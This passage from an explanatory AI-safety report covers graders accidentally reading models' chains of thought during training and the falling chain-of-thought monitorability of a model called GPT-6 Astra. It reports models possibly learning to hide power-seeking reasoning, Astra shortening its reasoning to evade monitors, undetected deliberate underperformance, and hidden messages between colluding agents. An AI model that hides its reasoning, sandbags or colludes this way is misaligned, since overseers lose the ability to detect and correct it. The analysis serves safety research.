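The monitor's verdict can still affect the reward in other ways. If the monitor blocks a message during training and the agents then fail their task, their reward falls just as if the developers had subtracted a penalty. If the developers instead discard flagged episodes, the only collusion training can reinforce is what the monitor missed.

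### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Developers have sometimes accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, collects several cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training.

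OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to scan its past training runs. Some of its graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, had been able to read the chains of thought. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the affected models' monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what it sees) had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely.

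Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but explains why these findings don't rule out harm. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning without changing the results of any test behind the monitorability score.

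Even very weak pressure on a model's reasoning can matter in a large enough training run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the available measurements could not rule out that reading the reasoning changed 1% of its scores. If training involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, the changed scores would have covered up to 1.5 billion of them. The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such statements at perhaps 3%. The reviewer also notes that penalizing only outputs can still change how a model reasons, so hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to protect it.

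OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable scores. If developers aim for high scores, the scores could also become weaker evidence of monitorability.

### Falling monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. When Astra misbehaved in tests, its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning.

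This was a change from OpenAI's earlier findings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale used at the time, did not appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* had found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but warned that agents that could reshape their reasoning when observed could make safety tests look better than they should. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's figures for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra controlled 60.9% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

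OpenAI has not established what caused the increase in control. In the system card, it writes that it is "fairly confident" that grading put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. This is a weaker claim than that no grader could read the chain of thought, and the earlier accident shows that a company can be mistaken about this for some time. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture do not explain the increase. It found that the increase went together with a growing ability to do tasks without any written reasoning.

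Others have looked for different causes. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about recurrent depth, a looped design that leaves part of a model's reasoning unwritten. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first report on the design had caused undue alarm, since the company had limited the looping. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for general progress to explain and appears mainly in tests where a model has something to hide. It suggests that Astra may have learned about monitoring from its pre-training text. An experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* is consistent with this, since documents about a monitor were enough to make a model's reasoning harder to read, but there is no direct evidence that this happened to Astra.

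The drop in monitorability also makes one of OpenAI's more encouraging results harder to interpret. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra could have misbehaved about half as often as Sol, or the monitor could have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior.

OpenAI has some grounds for the first explanation, because its monitor reads actions as well as reasoning. Many serious violations, such as deleting someone's data without permission, are visible in the actions alone. This is less true of subtler misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when told to do so, and it notes that actions alone rarely distinguish this from an honest failure. A hidden message between agents is at least as hard to recognise, so a similar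 fall in flags would be much weaker evidence that collusion had declined.
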